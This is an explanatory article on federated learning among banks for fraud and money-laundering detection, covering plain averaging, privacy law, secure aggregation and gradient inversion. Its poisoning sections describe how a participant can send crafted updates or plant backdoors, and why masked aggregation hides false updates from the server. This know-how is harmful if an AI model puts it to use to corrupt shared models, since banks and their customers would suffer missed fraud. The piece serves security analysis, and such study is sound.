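# Model poisoning in federated learning among banks: why a server that cannot inspect local data is exposed

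## How banks train a shared model without pooling their data

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model across several data holders, who share model updates but keep their data. Banks have tried it on payment fraud, money laundering and credit risk. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own customers' records, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The bank sends these changes to a server as its update. The server combines the updates from all the banks and sends the resulting shared model back to them.

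The server never receives the banks' records, so it cannot check what data a bank used to compute its update. A dishonest bank, or an intruder in an honest bank's systems, can therefore send an update designed to corrupt the shared model, which every participant then runs on its own customers. Researchers call this attack model poisoning.

### What a single bank can see

Banks take part because money laundering usually runs through several of them. *Project Aurora* (2023), a proof of concept from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, divides laundering into stages. Criminals first place the money in the financial system, then move it through layers of transfers until its origin is hard to trace, and then bring it back as apparently lawful wealth. The layering often relies on money mules, people who knowingly or unknowingly receive illegal funds and pass them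 on, and on splitting large sums into small transfers to avoid attention.

Suppose a gang holds 90,000 euros in an account at bank A. It sends 10,000 to each of nine mules, three at bank B, three at bank C and three at bank D, and every mule forwards the money to a shell company at bank E. Bank A sees a customer with nine outgoing payments. Bank B sees three customers who each received 10,000 euros and paid it out. Bank E sees a company with nine payers. Each of these patterns can be innocent, and only someone with the records of all five banks would notice that the money from one account ended up in another.

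BIS used artificial data, with laundering schemes planted among ordinary payments, to measure how many launderers banks miss with this partial view. BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2* describes the data as covering six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts. Fixed rules applied inside single banks found at most 25% of the launderers. A graph neural network, which learns from the links between accounts, found about 80% when it had the transactions of all the countries together.

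Some banks do pool their data. PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026) reported in November that five banks there had begun pooling transaction data to find scam patterns that a single lender could miss. Colliander's *Rivalerna går samman* (2026) describes a narrower exchange in Germany, where Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and the savings banks' association are forming a joint company against fraud. It will use multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let banks compare particular entries without revealing the underlying data to each other. A bank that spots a fraudulent account can warn the others, and each decides how to respond.

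With federated learning, the banks exchange only changes to a model, not transactions or warnings about accounts. This protects more information, but it also limits what the banks can detect. When BIS tested federated learning alone, the banks found twice as many launderers as the single-bank rules had found and raised 40% fewer false alarms, but they could still miss links between launderers at different banks because each bank still had only a partial view. In the example above, bank B might now recognise its three mules, but it still could not follow the money to bank E. Not all of the gain came from working together, since learned models inside single banks had already cut false alarms by about 40% compared with the rules.

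### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (Kennedy, Hilal and Momeni, 2025) describes the standard procedure. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes the same procedure for Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks.

The server sends the current shared model to every bank. Each bank runs the model on past transactions whose outcomes it knows, compares the model's scores with those outcomes, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over its records. Then it subtracts the parameters it received from its new ones and sends the difference to the server as its update, with one number for each parameter. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it out to start the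 next round. The banks stop when further rounds no longer improve the model.

The simplest way to combine the updates is plain averaging, which the literature calls FedAvg. If G is the old shared model, G′ the new one, and u₁ to uₖ are the updates from k banks, then

G′ = G + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₖuₖ

Each bank's weight is the number of records it declares divided by the total declared by all the banks. The weights w₁ to wₖ therefore add up to 1, and a bank that declares twice as many records as another gets twice the weight.

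Suppose three banks declare 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 records, so their updates get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One parameter of the shared model is at 0.40, and the banks' updates for it are +0.10, −0.05 and +0.20. The server computes 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.075 and adds the result to the parameter, which becomes 0.475. It does the same for every other parameter.

This sum does not depend on how a bank arrived at its numbers. If the third bank had made up its +0.20 without training on anything, the server would still have calculated 0.475. The banks also supply the record counts, which the server cannot verify because it has no access to the records.

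The system may also hide individual updates from the server. In the design that Dave and Santhanagopalan describe, the server runs inside secure hardware and computes the weighted average under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

### Few participants with different customers

Federated learning among banks is usually called cross-silo, because a few institutions take part and all of them join every round. In cross-device federated learning, the server samples a few devices each round from a very large number of phones or similar devices. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) says that the cross-silo kind usually involves at most a hundred organisations, while the cross-device kind can involve millions of devices. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts the number of organisations at two to hundreds. Both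 kinds have uses in finance, and Kennedy and colleagues name mobile banking apps and payment terminals as settings for the cross-device kind.

When phones train a shared model, a phone drops out if its battery or network connection no longer meets the requirements, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes, and the server may never select it again. A bank has its own computing centre and a contract with the other participants. Its updates also affect the shared model much more. With five banks of equal size, each bank's update has a weight of 0.2 in every round, whereas a phone's update in a sample of a thousand has a weight of about 0.001 in the rounds that include it.

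Usually each bank holds the same kinds of information about its own customers. *Scalable federated machine learning with FEDn* (2021) also lists a variant in which the parties hold different kinds of information about the same customers, as a bank and a phone company might.

Customers can differ a great deal from bank to bank. A retail bank sees stolen cards and newly opened accounts that somebody empties within hours. A bank for large companies sees forged invoices that divert a payment to a supplier. A transfer of 500,000 dollars late at night is alarming at the first bank and routine at the second. Training at the retail bank therefore makes the model more likely to flag large transfers, while training at the corporate bank makes it less likely to, even though both banks train honestly. Such differences between the banks' data are called heterogeneity. Heterogeneity complicates the averaging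 and makes false updates harder to find, because an unusual update may come from a bank whose customers are different from the others'.

Heterogeneity is also why the banks can learn from each other. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*. The researchers came from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the security firm DeepTempo, and the banks J.P. Morgan, BNY and Royal Bank of Canada. They simulated five banks with 200,000 payments each, of which 0.5% to 0.6% were fraudulent. The average payment ranged from about 25,000 dollars at one bank to almost 1.8 million at another.

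The team planted four kinds of fraud, and no bank's training data contained all of them:

- payments made far from where the customer should be
- large payments from very new accounts
- sudden activity on dormant accounts
- far more transactions than the type of account normally produces

The researchers then trained the same small neural network in three ways and scored each by F1, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

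| Training arrangement | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Each bank alone | 0.643 |
| Federated, plain averaging | 0.903 |
| All data pooled | 0.925 |

Because the network and the training settings stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of collaboration better than Aurora's does. Federated training closed over nine tenths of the gap between training alone and pooling all the data. Banks scored above 0.94 on kinds of fraud absent from their own training data, so knowledge passed between banks through the updates. Most of the improvement came within three to five rounds. Two more elaborate methods, one of which keeps each bank's model close to the shared one, scored 0.903 and 0.905, practically the same as plain averaging.

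The test was probably easier than real life because the simulated banks were all the same size, and their frauds followed written rules and fell into clear categories. Roth and colleagues also assumed that all five banks behaved honestly, and say they did not evaluate model poisoning.

### Trials and early uses

The largest publicly reported exercise among actual banks is Swift's. According to Swift's first announcement, it began with ten institutions, including HSBC and Deutsche Bank. It had grown to twelve when Dave and Santhanagopalan described it in December 2024. In September 2025, Swift (2025) reported results with thirteen, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo.

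In one part of the trial, banks used privacy-enhancing technologies to check intelligence on suspicious accounts with each other in real time. In the other, they used federated learning to train an anomaly detector on ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift said it intended to recruit more participants and then run a second phase on real transactions.

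As of early December 2026, there was no public report that this second phase had begun. Ittai Dayan, the head of Rhino Federated Computing, which supplies the training platform, discussed the work with Swift in a 2026 FinTech Global interview, *Inside Rhino’s push to make privacy-preserving AML collaboration work*. He described it as a proof of concept involving several banks and said that the technology had been straightforward, while trust and governance had been harder. Every compliance officer, he said, first asked how to be sure that the bank's data never leaves. Besides this worry about what other banks might learn, poisoning raises the concern that one bank might harm the others.

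Swift's result supports the case for collaboration but provides little evidence about safety. The announcement gives a ratio but no detection or false-alarm rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the shared model went from finding 10% of the frauds to 20% or from 45% to 90%. The frauds were known ones in artificial data, whereas real criminals change their methods once a detector starts catching them. The announcement also reports no test in which a participant sent a false update. A trial with only honest participants can show that averaging works when everyone follows the procedure, but not how the shared model performs when one bank does not.

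Federated learning has an older history in credit scoring. *The Effects of Data Imbalance Under a Federated Learning Approach* (2024) records that WeBank, a Chinese internet bank, introduced it to manage the credit risk of businesses. The bank used logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each fact about a borrower by a weight and turns the total into a probability. Kennedy and colleagues review a later simulation in which 14 institutions predicted mortgage defaults from American loan data. The federated model reached 99.04% accuracy, against 95.04% for models trained locally. Surprisingly, it also beat the model trained on pooled data. Kennedy and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound, since the data came from the mortgage crisis of 2006 to 2009 and real consortia will have less even data.

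### Kinds of poisoning

A participant can interfere with the training at two points, in its own data or in the update it sends:

- **Data poisoning** means corrupting the local training data or labels and then computing the update by the normal procedure, as when an employee marks confirmed frauds as legitimate before the bank trains.
- **Model poisoning** means sending a crafted update in order to corrupt the shared model, as when an intruder replaces the bank's honest update with numbers chosen to lower the risk score of certain transfers.

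The attacker's aim is a separate matter:

- **An untargeted attack** is poisoning meant to make the shared model worse in general, so that all the banks miss more fraud and block more honest payments.
- **A backdoor** is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as a credit model that approves any application with a certain odd combination of details and judges all others normally.

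*Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) says an adversarial bank might pursue both aims, and gives random noise as an example of a cruder attack. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes a subtler attack in lending, in which malicious updates bias the shared model towards approving loans or shifting risk limits for selected profiles. The survey attributes the vulnerability to the server's inability to verify the data behind an update.

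Either kind of tampering can serve either aim. An employee who relabels only the transfers to one shell company is using data poisoning to plant a backdoor. The bank's software then trains as it should and sends an update correctly calculated from false records.

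## What the law stops banks and the server from seeing

An employee who relabels frauds as honest payments leaves traces in the bank's files, such as complaints from the customers who lost money. Anyone who could read those files, or compare them with the records of the banks that received the payments, might notice the tampering. The server can do neither, which technical papers usually attribute to privacy law. Privacy law does restrict what a bank may share about its customers, but it allows more sharing than those papers tend to assume, especially for fighting crime. It also does much less to stop the server from looking at a single bank's update.

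### Consent under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires at least one of six legal bases for any use of personal data. Article 6(1) lists them, and consent is one. The others, as Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* summarises them, are a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests that the person's own interests or rights do not override. Papers on federated learning commonly claim, wrongly, that the GDPR forbids banks to share customer data without the customer's consent. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, also requires only one basis.

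Consent would work poorly for fraud detection anyway. Customers can refuse it or withdraw it later, so a money launderer could opt out of the training data.

A bank that wants to share data against fraud would more likely rely on legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). It must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against those of its customers. Recital 47, in the European Union's *GDPR Recitals* (2016), says that processing "strictly necessary" to prevent fraud is a legitimate interest. Recitals explain a regulation and are not binding by themselves, but authorities follow this one. *Legitimate interest* (2024), a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, lists fraud prevention as an example. According to *When can we rely on legitimate interests*, guidance from the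 ICO, the British regulator, a company that can show it needs the data to prevent fraud may keep the weighing of interests brief.

Necessity is harder to show when a bank wants to hand over the records of all its customers. In the simulation by Roth and colleagues, federated training worked almost as well as pooling all the data. If banks can get similar results without moving any records, a regulator may well ask why they need to move them. BIS's experiment supports the opposite argument, because federated learning alone still missed links between launderers at different banks. But that result would more easily justify matching particular suspicious payments than copying every customer's history.

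The weight given to customers' interests in the balance depends partly on what they expect. According to the British text of recital 47 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, those interests may prevail where customers do not reasonably expect further use of their data. Most customers probably expect their bank to screen payments for fraud, but fewer would expect four rival banks to receive their payment history. How strictly to apply these tests is disputed. CIPL (2024), a think tank with corporate members, told the EDPB that the board's guidelines read recital 47 too restrictively and should leave companies room to respond as fraud changes.

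The legal basis also depends on who runs the server. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when carrying out their official tasks, so a central bank that pooled payment data as part of its duties would need another basis, such as a public-interest task laid down in law.

### Limits on purpose and quantity

A bank with a legal basis must still follow the GDPR's general principles. Under purpose limitation, it must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use them for an incompatible one. Under data minimisation, it may use only the data the purpose requires.

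If five banks pooled their payment data to detect fraud, purpose limitation would stop one of them from searching the pool for its rivals' richest customers and offering them loans. Data minimisation would keep out details that the detector does not need, such as the free-text line in which a customer mentions a medical bill. A column that labels named people as fraudsters may also fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, which allows a private company to process data about criminal offences only where EU or national law authorises it.

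The same principles apply if the banks pool no data and the server's operator only wants to inspect the data behind an update. A bank could defend the purpose of such an inspection, which is to protect a shared fraud model from false data. Giving the operator a sample of a few hundred labelled payments, without names, would be much easier to defend than giving it permanent access to every account.

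Credit models have a weaker legal position than fraud models. Recital 47 names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest but does not mention lending, so banks that wanted to pool loan records would have to establish their legitimate interest without relying on it.

### Sharing suspicions in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 lets a bank share a customer's personal information with an unaffiliated company unless the customer opts out. The bank must first notify the customer and give them a chance to do so, according to govinfo's *Obligations with respect to disclosures of personal information*, the official text of the relevant section. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §6802*, a summary of the section, lists exceptions to this requirement, including fraud prevention, reports to credit agencies and disclosures that other laws require.

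Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 adds a safe harbour, which protects banks from liability if they follow its conditions. The protection covers both sharing information and not telling the person concerned, according to the law firm McDermott's analysis, *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). The *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that fights financial crime, sets out the conditions. A bank must register, check that the recipient has too, keep the information secure, and use it only for purposes such as reporting suspected crime or deciding whether to open an account.

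For years banks hesitated to use the safe harbour for fraud. The statute names only terrorism and money laundering, as Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) points out. On June 12, 2026, FinCEN replaced its fact sheet with one that explicitly covers fraud. FinCEN reasons that money laundering means dealing in the proceeds of certain listed crimes, which include several kinds of fraud, so a bank that suspects fraud also has reason to suspect laundering. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* explains that the bank can rely on this suspicion without identifying any laundered money.

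Banks may now share alerts from their monitoring systems in real time through electronic platforms. The U.S. Treasury's examples of useful information include camera footage, internet addresses, and new payees who soon receive large transfers. The OCC's *Notification* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, confirms that a bank may send a warning even if it has no reason to think the fraudster is a customer of the recipient.

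FinCEN clarified the existing law without changing it, and the 2020 fact sheet had already included fraud among the crimes behind money laundering. *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud* (Pape, 2026) reports that, by FinCEN's count, most of the information banks share under the programme concerns fraud. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, welcomed the clarification but wants Congress to write the protection into the statute (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). The request makes sense because FinCEN can revise a fact sheet far more easily than Congress can amend a law.

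None of this gives banks a ready-made right to pool training data. The safe harbour covers information about activity a bank suspects, but a fraud detector must also learn from honest payments. In the simulation by Roth and colleagues, each bank had 200,000 payments, about 1,000 of them fraudulent. The safe harbour might cover those 1,000 and some honest payments that looked suspicious, but not the great majority of the other 199,000. To share the rest, the banks would have to rely on the fraud exception in Gramm-Leach-Bliley, without the protection of section 314(b).

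The safe harbour could cover a consortium in other respects. In the 2020 fact sheet, FinCEN accepted that banks can form an association by contract and that a company that isn't a bank can run it. A technology firm could therefore operate a platform where member banks share suspicions.

International consortia face a further limit. FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing* (2025) encourages American banks to exchange information with foreign ones, but the section 314(b) safe harbour protects them only if the foreign bank is itself subject to American anti-money-laundering rules and has registered. Otherwise, McDermott notes, the American bank must consider Gramm-Leach-Bliley, state laws and other privacy statutes. A project like Swift's, with banks from many countries, could not rely on section 314(b) for all its members.

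### Confidential reports and bank secrecy

When an American bank suspects a crime, it files a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN. It may not show the report to other banks or disclose anything that would reveal whether one exists. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains that the rule prevents a suspect from learning of the report and then moving the money, destroying evidence or fleeing. In September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators issued a joint statement on how banks may discuss suspicious activity with customers, but they left the prohibition unchanged.

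Section 314(b) does not lift this ban either. Banks may discuss a report only if they have filed it jointly or are considering doing so, but they may share the facts behind a report. In the earlier example, if both banks are subject to American law and bank B has reported its three mules, B can tell bank E that each of them received 10,000 euros and forwarded the money within hours, but not that it filed a report.

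For a model that detects money laundering, this prohibition affects the labels. A bank seldom learns whether a suspicious customer really was a launderer, so its own reports are often the best labels it has. In federated learning, it can train on them without sending them anywhere. But the server's operator cannot ask to see the reports behind the labels, even if the bank is willing to show them. An insider who removes the "suspicious" label from certain transfers is therefore tampering with the one column that no outsider except the authorities may check. The bank might still show the operator the underlying payments, and the operator could judge whether they looked suspicious, but it could not confirm what the bank had reported.

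Bank secrecy is an older duty to keep customers' affairs confidential, and it varies by country. In Switzerland, a banker can go to prison for deliberately revealing client information. In England, the duty is part of the contract between bank and customer, and since Tournier (1924) the courts have recognised four exceptions: legal compulsion, a duty to the public, the bank's own interests and the customer's consent. A Swiss and an English bank in one consortium may therefore face different limits on the same kind of record, and a transfer that satisfies the GDPR may still breach secrecy. Because the duty concerns identifiable customers, an update that revealed nothing about any customer would probably fall outside it.

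### European partnerships from July 2027

The EU has adopted its own rule on sharing information about money laundering, but it does not apply yet. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1624* (2024) records that the new anti-money-laundering regulation came into force in July 2024 and applies from July 10, 2027. Its Article 75, the European Union's *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), lets banks and other companies with anti-money-laundering duties form partnerships, with or without public authorities. They may exchange information about customers, transactions, risks and suspicions, subject to detailed conditions:

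- Before the partnership starts, its members assess the risks to personal data and notify their supervisors, who verify the safeguards.
- Members share information only about customers who present a higher risk, or about whom they need to know more in order to judge the risk.
- A bank that receives a warning makes its own assessment before it refuses a customer or closes an account.
- If AI generated the information, people must have overseen the process adequately.
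- Members exchange information from suspicion reports only with the agreement of the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that received the report.

Where supervisors think it necessary, the partnership must also commission an independent audit.

These conditions suit exchanging warnings, such as a message from bank B to bank E about a mule, much better than pooling training data, because most customers in a training set present no special risk. Like section 314(b) for American banks, Article 75 therefore allows European banks to share suspicious cases but gives them no basis for sharing ordinary ones.

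Its effect on federated learning is less clear. Article 75's list of information that members may exchange does not include model parameters. If an update contains no customer information, the article does not apply to it. If someone could extract customer information from the update, the conditions might apply, including the restriction to higher-risk customers, which a bank that trains on all its customers could hardly meet. The EDPB and the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority announced in July 2026 that they would write joint guidelines on such partnerships. They plan to consult the public in the first half of 2027, so banks may have little time between the final guidelines and the start date.

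### What regulators say about updates

The legal status of an update thus depends on whether it contains personal data. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) warns against assuming that updates or the finished model are anonymous. Whoever is responsible for the data must assess at the outset whether someone could extract information about an individual from what the participants in that system exchange. The paper describes this risk as real but limited, because reconstructing training data from updates is difficult and works for only a fraction of the data. It was written by staff of the Spanish data protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, but it describes the technology and does not set out an official EDPS position.

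If updates do contain personal data, the server's operator needs a legal basis to handle them and must protect them, but it may still be allowed to inspect them. The banks could give it access to each update under a contract, just as companies routinely let outside firms process personal data on their behalf.

The ICO gives similarly conditional advice in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a post on a British government blog. Companies should consider whether an attacker could observe a single participant's update, follow the model's changes over time, or manipulate the model. If they find that the exchanged information might expose identifiable people, they should combine federated learning with other privacy techniques.

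Several techniques could meet that advice, but they hide different things from the server. The ICO mentions secure communication protocols, such as the encryption used by ordinary websites. These stop outsiders from reading an update in transit, but the server can still read it. The ICO also mentions differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a particular person. If each bank adds the noise itself, the server still sees each bank's update, with the noise included. Secure aggregation hides the separate updates from the server. The technique a consortium needs depends on the risk it has found and how far the banks trust the operator.

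*TechDispatch* recommends protecting confidentiality with cryptographic methods that combine updates without revealing them. It also suggests examining the updates for statistical anomalies to counter poisoning. These measures conflict because a server that learns only the sum of the updates cannot examine each one, and the paper does not explain how a consortium could do both. It acknowledges that federated learning makes data quality harder to check, because nobody can compare one bank's data with another's and it may be difficult to judge whether a source is credible.

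### What banks withhold by choice

Banks also have commercial reasons to keep payment records secret, since the records would show a competitor which customers are profitable and which kinds of fraud a bank fails to catch. A model update reveals less, but a bank may still not want rivals, or a technology supplier that also works for them, to study it.

Banks' caution limits sharing further. Sharing under section 314(b) is voluntary, and a bank that shares too much risks fines and lawsuits. It usually risks nothing by sharing too little, even when the law would have protected it. The law firm McDermott reports that banks have held back fraud information because they were unsure of the programme's scope and worried about confidentiality. It adds that examiners may come to expect banks to use the programme, which would make holding back less comfortable.

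Swift's system uses secure aggregation, but none of the statutes above requires that design. A consortium could instead let the operator, or an auditor all the banks trust, see each update under a duty of confidentiality. The consortium would have to justify and secure this access, which its risk assessment might rule out in some cases. Privacy law therefore explains far more about why the server cannot see the banks' records than about why it cannot see their updates.

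| Legal position | Information | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Law forbids | Showing the server an American suspicious-activity report, or revealing that one exists | Confidentiality of reports; banks that file jointly may discuss the joint report |
| Law forbids | Exchanging European suspicion reports without official agreement | Article 75, from July 2027; the financial intelligence unit must agree |
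| Law forbids | Revealing client information where secrecy is a criminal matter and no exception applies | National bank secrecy, as in Switzerland |
| Law permits under conditions | Pooling or inspecting European customer records to prevent fraud | A legal basis such as legitimate interests, strict necessity, purpose limitation and data minimisation |
| Law permits under conditions | Sharing suspected fraud or laundering between American banks | Section 314(b): registration, security and permitted uses |
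| Law permits under conditions | Sharing ordinary American payment records to prevent fraud | The fraud exception in Gramm-Leach-Bliley, without the section 314(b) safe harbour |
| Law permits under conditions | Sharing warnings about higher-risk European customers | Article 75, from July 2027 |
| Law permits under conditions | Letting the server see each bank's update | If the update contains personal data: a legal basis, a risk assessment and suitable safeguards |
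| Banks choose to withhold | Individual updates, where the risk assessment does not require concealment | Distrust of the operator or of rival banks |
| Banks choose to withhold | Suspicions that section 314(b) would let them share | Caution about liability and confidentiality |
| Banks choose to withhold | Data on profitable customers and undetected fraud | Commercial secrecy, often alongside legal limits |

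## How secure aggregation hides each bank's update

A bank computes its update from customer records, and the server can sometimes work backwards from the update to those records. Secure aggregation prevents this by giving the server only the total of all the updates. This protects customers, but it also takes away the server's best chance of noticing a false update.

### How an update can reveal a record

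The simplest leak occurs in the first layer of a neural network. Each neuron in that layer multiplies each fact about a payment by a weight, adds the products to a number called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. If the result is negative, training on that payment does not change the neuron's weights or bias.

If the result is positive, training changes each weight by the change in the bias multiplied by the corresponding fact. Suppose a bank trains on one payment with an amount of 0.9 and an account age of 0.1, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the bias changes by 0.2, the weight for the amount changes by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the weight for the account age by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The server receives all three changes, so it can recover both facts about the payment by dividing 0.18 and 0.02 by 0.2.

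Researchers call this kind of reconstruction gradient inversion. It is harder when a bank trains on a batch of many payments, because several payments usually affect the same neuron and the division then gives only a mixture of their facts. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, found a way to untangle many of these mixtures. The server first recovers the payments that are alone in affecting at least one neuron. It then calculates what they contributed to the update and subtracts it, which leaves other payments alone on other neurons. The server repeats this until no remaining payment is alone on any neuron.

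Seven of the eight data sets contained images. The eighth, a table of smartphone sensor readings, is the closest to bank records. A server that only observed the update recovered all the records in a batch of 64, exactly and with their labels. It recovered 47.5% of a batch of 128 and 11.5% of a batch of 256.

These figures hold under narrow conditions. The network had two layers and still had its random starting weights, and the participant sent the result of a single training step on a single batch. Under plain averaging, a bank takes many steps and sends only the net change, a case that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave for future work. Banks also train on far more payments than these batches contained. The result shows that an update can contain complete records, but not that a server could extract them from a bank's ordinary update.

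*TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) tested an attack under conditions closer to ordinary training. The attack starts with invented records, computes the update they would produce, and adjusts the records until that update resembles the real one. On American census data, with 32 records and 40 local training steps, it recovered 73.7% of the facts. Guessing from the usual values in each column recovered 57.7%, so most of the apparent success came from predictable columns. The attack did worse than guessing against logistic regression, the simple model that WeBank used for credit risk. In a test with one training step, adding a little random noise reduced the attack to the level of guessing and lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

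A dishonest server can do more than one that only observes. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that alters the model it sends out so that it can separate individual records, and that can verify which of its reconstructions are correct. In this scenario, the banks apply whatever model they receive without checking it.

Researchers disagree about how much this leakage matters in practice. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) judged it improbable that a server following the protocol could reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned models, but they leave open whether the same holds for tabular data. They also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The project apparently stopped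 because the Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information, although nobody has demonstrated such a leak on a working system.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record may be able to find out whether a participant trained on it without reconstructing any data. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) explains the usual clue: a model has already adapted to the records it trained on, so they produce small changes, while unfamiliar records tend to produce larger ones. *United We Defend* (2026) reports that attacks become stronger when they track these signals over several rounds. For a bank, membership alone can be confidential. Someone who learns that a certain payment was in bank B's training data also learns that the payer or the recipient banks there. If bank B trained part of its model only on suspicious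 accounts, membership in that training data also reveals that the bank considered the account suspicious.

### Adding up masked updates

The server doesn't need to see any single bank's update to improve the shared model, because plain averaging uses only the weighted sum of the updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) built a protocol on this observation in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They designed it for phones, but it works the same way for banks.

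Each pair of banks first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One bank adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. The masks make each bank's update unreadable, but they cancel when the server adds all the masked updates together.

Suppose banks A, B and C hold updates of 2, 5 and −40 for one parameter. A and B share the mask 17, A and C share 8, and B and C share 30. The first bank in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it. All calculations are modulo 100, so numbers wrap around after 99 as the hours on a clock wrap around after 12. The numbers from 0 to 49 stand for themselves, and those from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1.

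| Bank | Update | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 17 + 8 | 27 |
| B | 5 | 5 − 17 + 30 | 18 |
| C | −40 | −40 − 8 − 30 = −78 | 22 |
| Total | −33 | all masks cancel | 67, which stands for −33 |

The server receives 27, 18 and 22. It adds them, gets 67 and reads this as −33, the correct sum of 2, 5 and −40.

Wrapping makes the masks safe. Without it, C would have sent −78, and the server could have suspected a large negative update. With it, C is equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99, whatever its update is, so the server learns nothing about the update from seeing 22. For example, C would also have sent 22 if its update had been 4 and its masks 52 and 30.

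A real update contains thousands or millions of parameters, and each needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging that many random numbers, each pair of banks exchanges public keys through the server and derives from them a shared secret that the server cannot compute. Both banks feed the secret into the same generator, which gives them identical lists of masks. They also convert the decimals in their updates to whole numbers and use a much larger modulus. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which describes a protocol for medical institutions, uses a modulus of 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

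Secure aggregation can also weight each bank's update by its number of records. Each bank multiplies its update by that number before masking it, and masks the number as well. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of records to get the weighted average. In this version, the server no longer sees how many records each bank declares, so it cannot question a small bank that suddenly declares ten million.

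Suppose the total for this parameter was between 5 and 15 in every earlier round. The server would notice that −33 is unusual, but it could not tell which bank caused it. A might have sent −40 while the other two sent 2 and 5, or all three might have sent −11. Both cases give the same total, and the masks make the three numbers the server receives equally consistent with either.

Normal variation between rounds could easily hide a smaller false update. If honest training would have given C an update of 4 and C used −4 instead, the total would be 3 rather than 11.

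Bonawitz and colleagues proved that the server learns the banks' inputs only in aggregate. Their proof does not require the inputs to come from honest training. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can therefore submit any erroneous parameters, and that the server may have no validation data of its own for testing the resulting model.

### When a bank drops out

The masks cancel only if every bank sends its number. If C's connection fails after the banks have agreed on the masks, the server receives only 27 and 18. These add up to 45, but A's and B's updates add up to 7. The difference of 38 comes from the mask A shares with C and the mask B shares with C.

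To prepare for dropouts, each bank splits its secret key into shares and gives one to each of the others. A certain number of shares together reveal the key, and fewer reveal nothing. When C drops out, A and B give the server their shares of C's key. The server uses them to recompute the masks 8 and 30 and subtracts those masks from the total.

This creates a danger if C was only slow. Its 22 might arrive after the server has learned the masks, and the server could then calculate 22 + 8 + 30 = 60, which stands for −40, C's private update. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains how the original protocol avoids this. Each bank adds a second mask that no partner knows, and splits that mask into shares too. At the end of the round, the other banks help the server remove either a missing bank's pairwise masks or a present bank's second mask, but never both for the same bank.

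Banks drop out less often than the phones Bonawitz and colleagues designed the protocol for, but a consortium of five banks still has to plan for maintenance windows and failed network connections.

### Encryption that permits addition

Homomorphic encryption is another way to hide each bank's update. The banks encrypt their updates, and the server adds the encrypted updates without decrypting them, which gives an encrypted total.

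Somebody must still decrypt that total. If the server had the key, it could also decrypt each bank's update. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post from the US standards agency, describes two solutions. A separate party can hold the key and decrypt only totals. This works as long as that party never colludes with the server. Alternatively, the banks can split the key among themselves, so that they must work together to decrypt a total.

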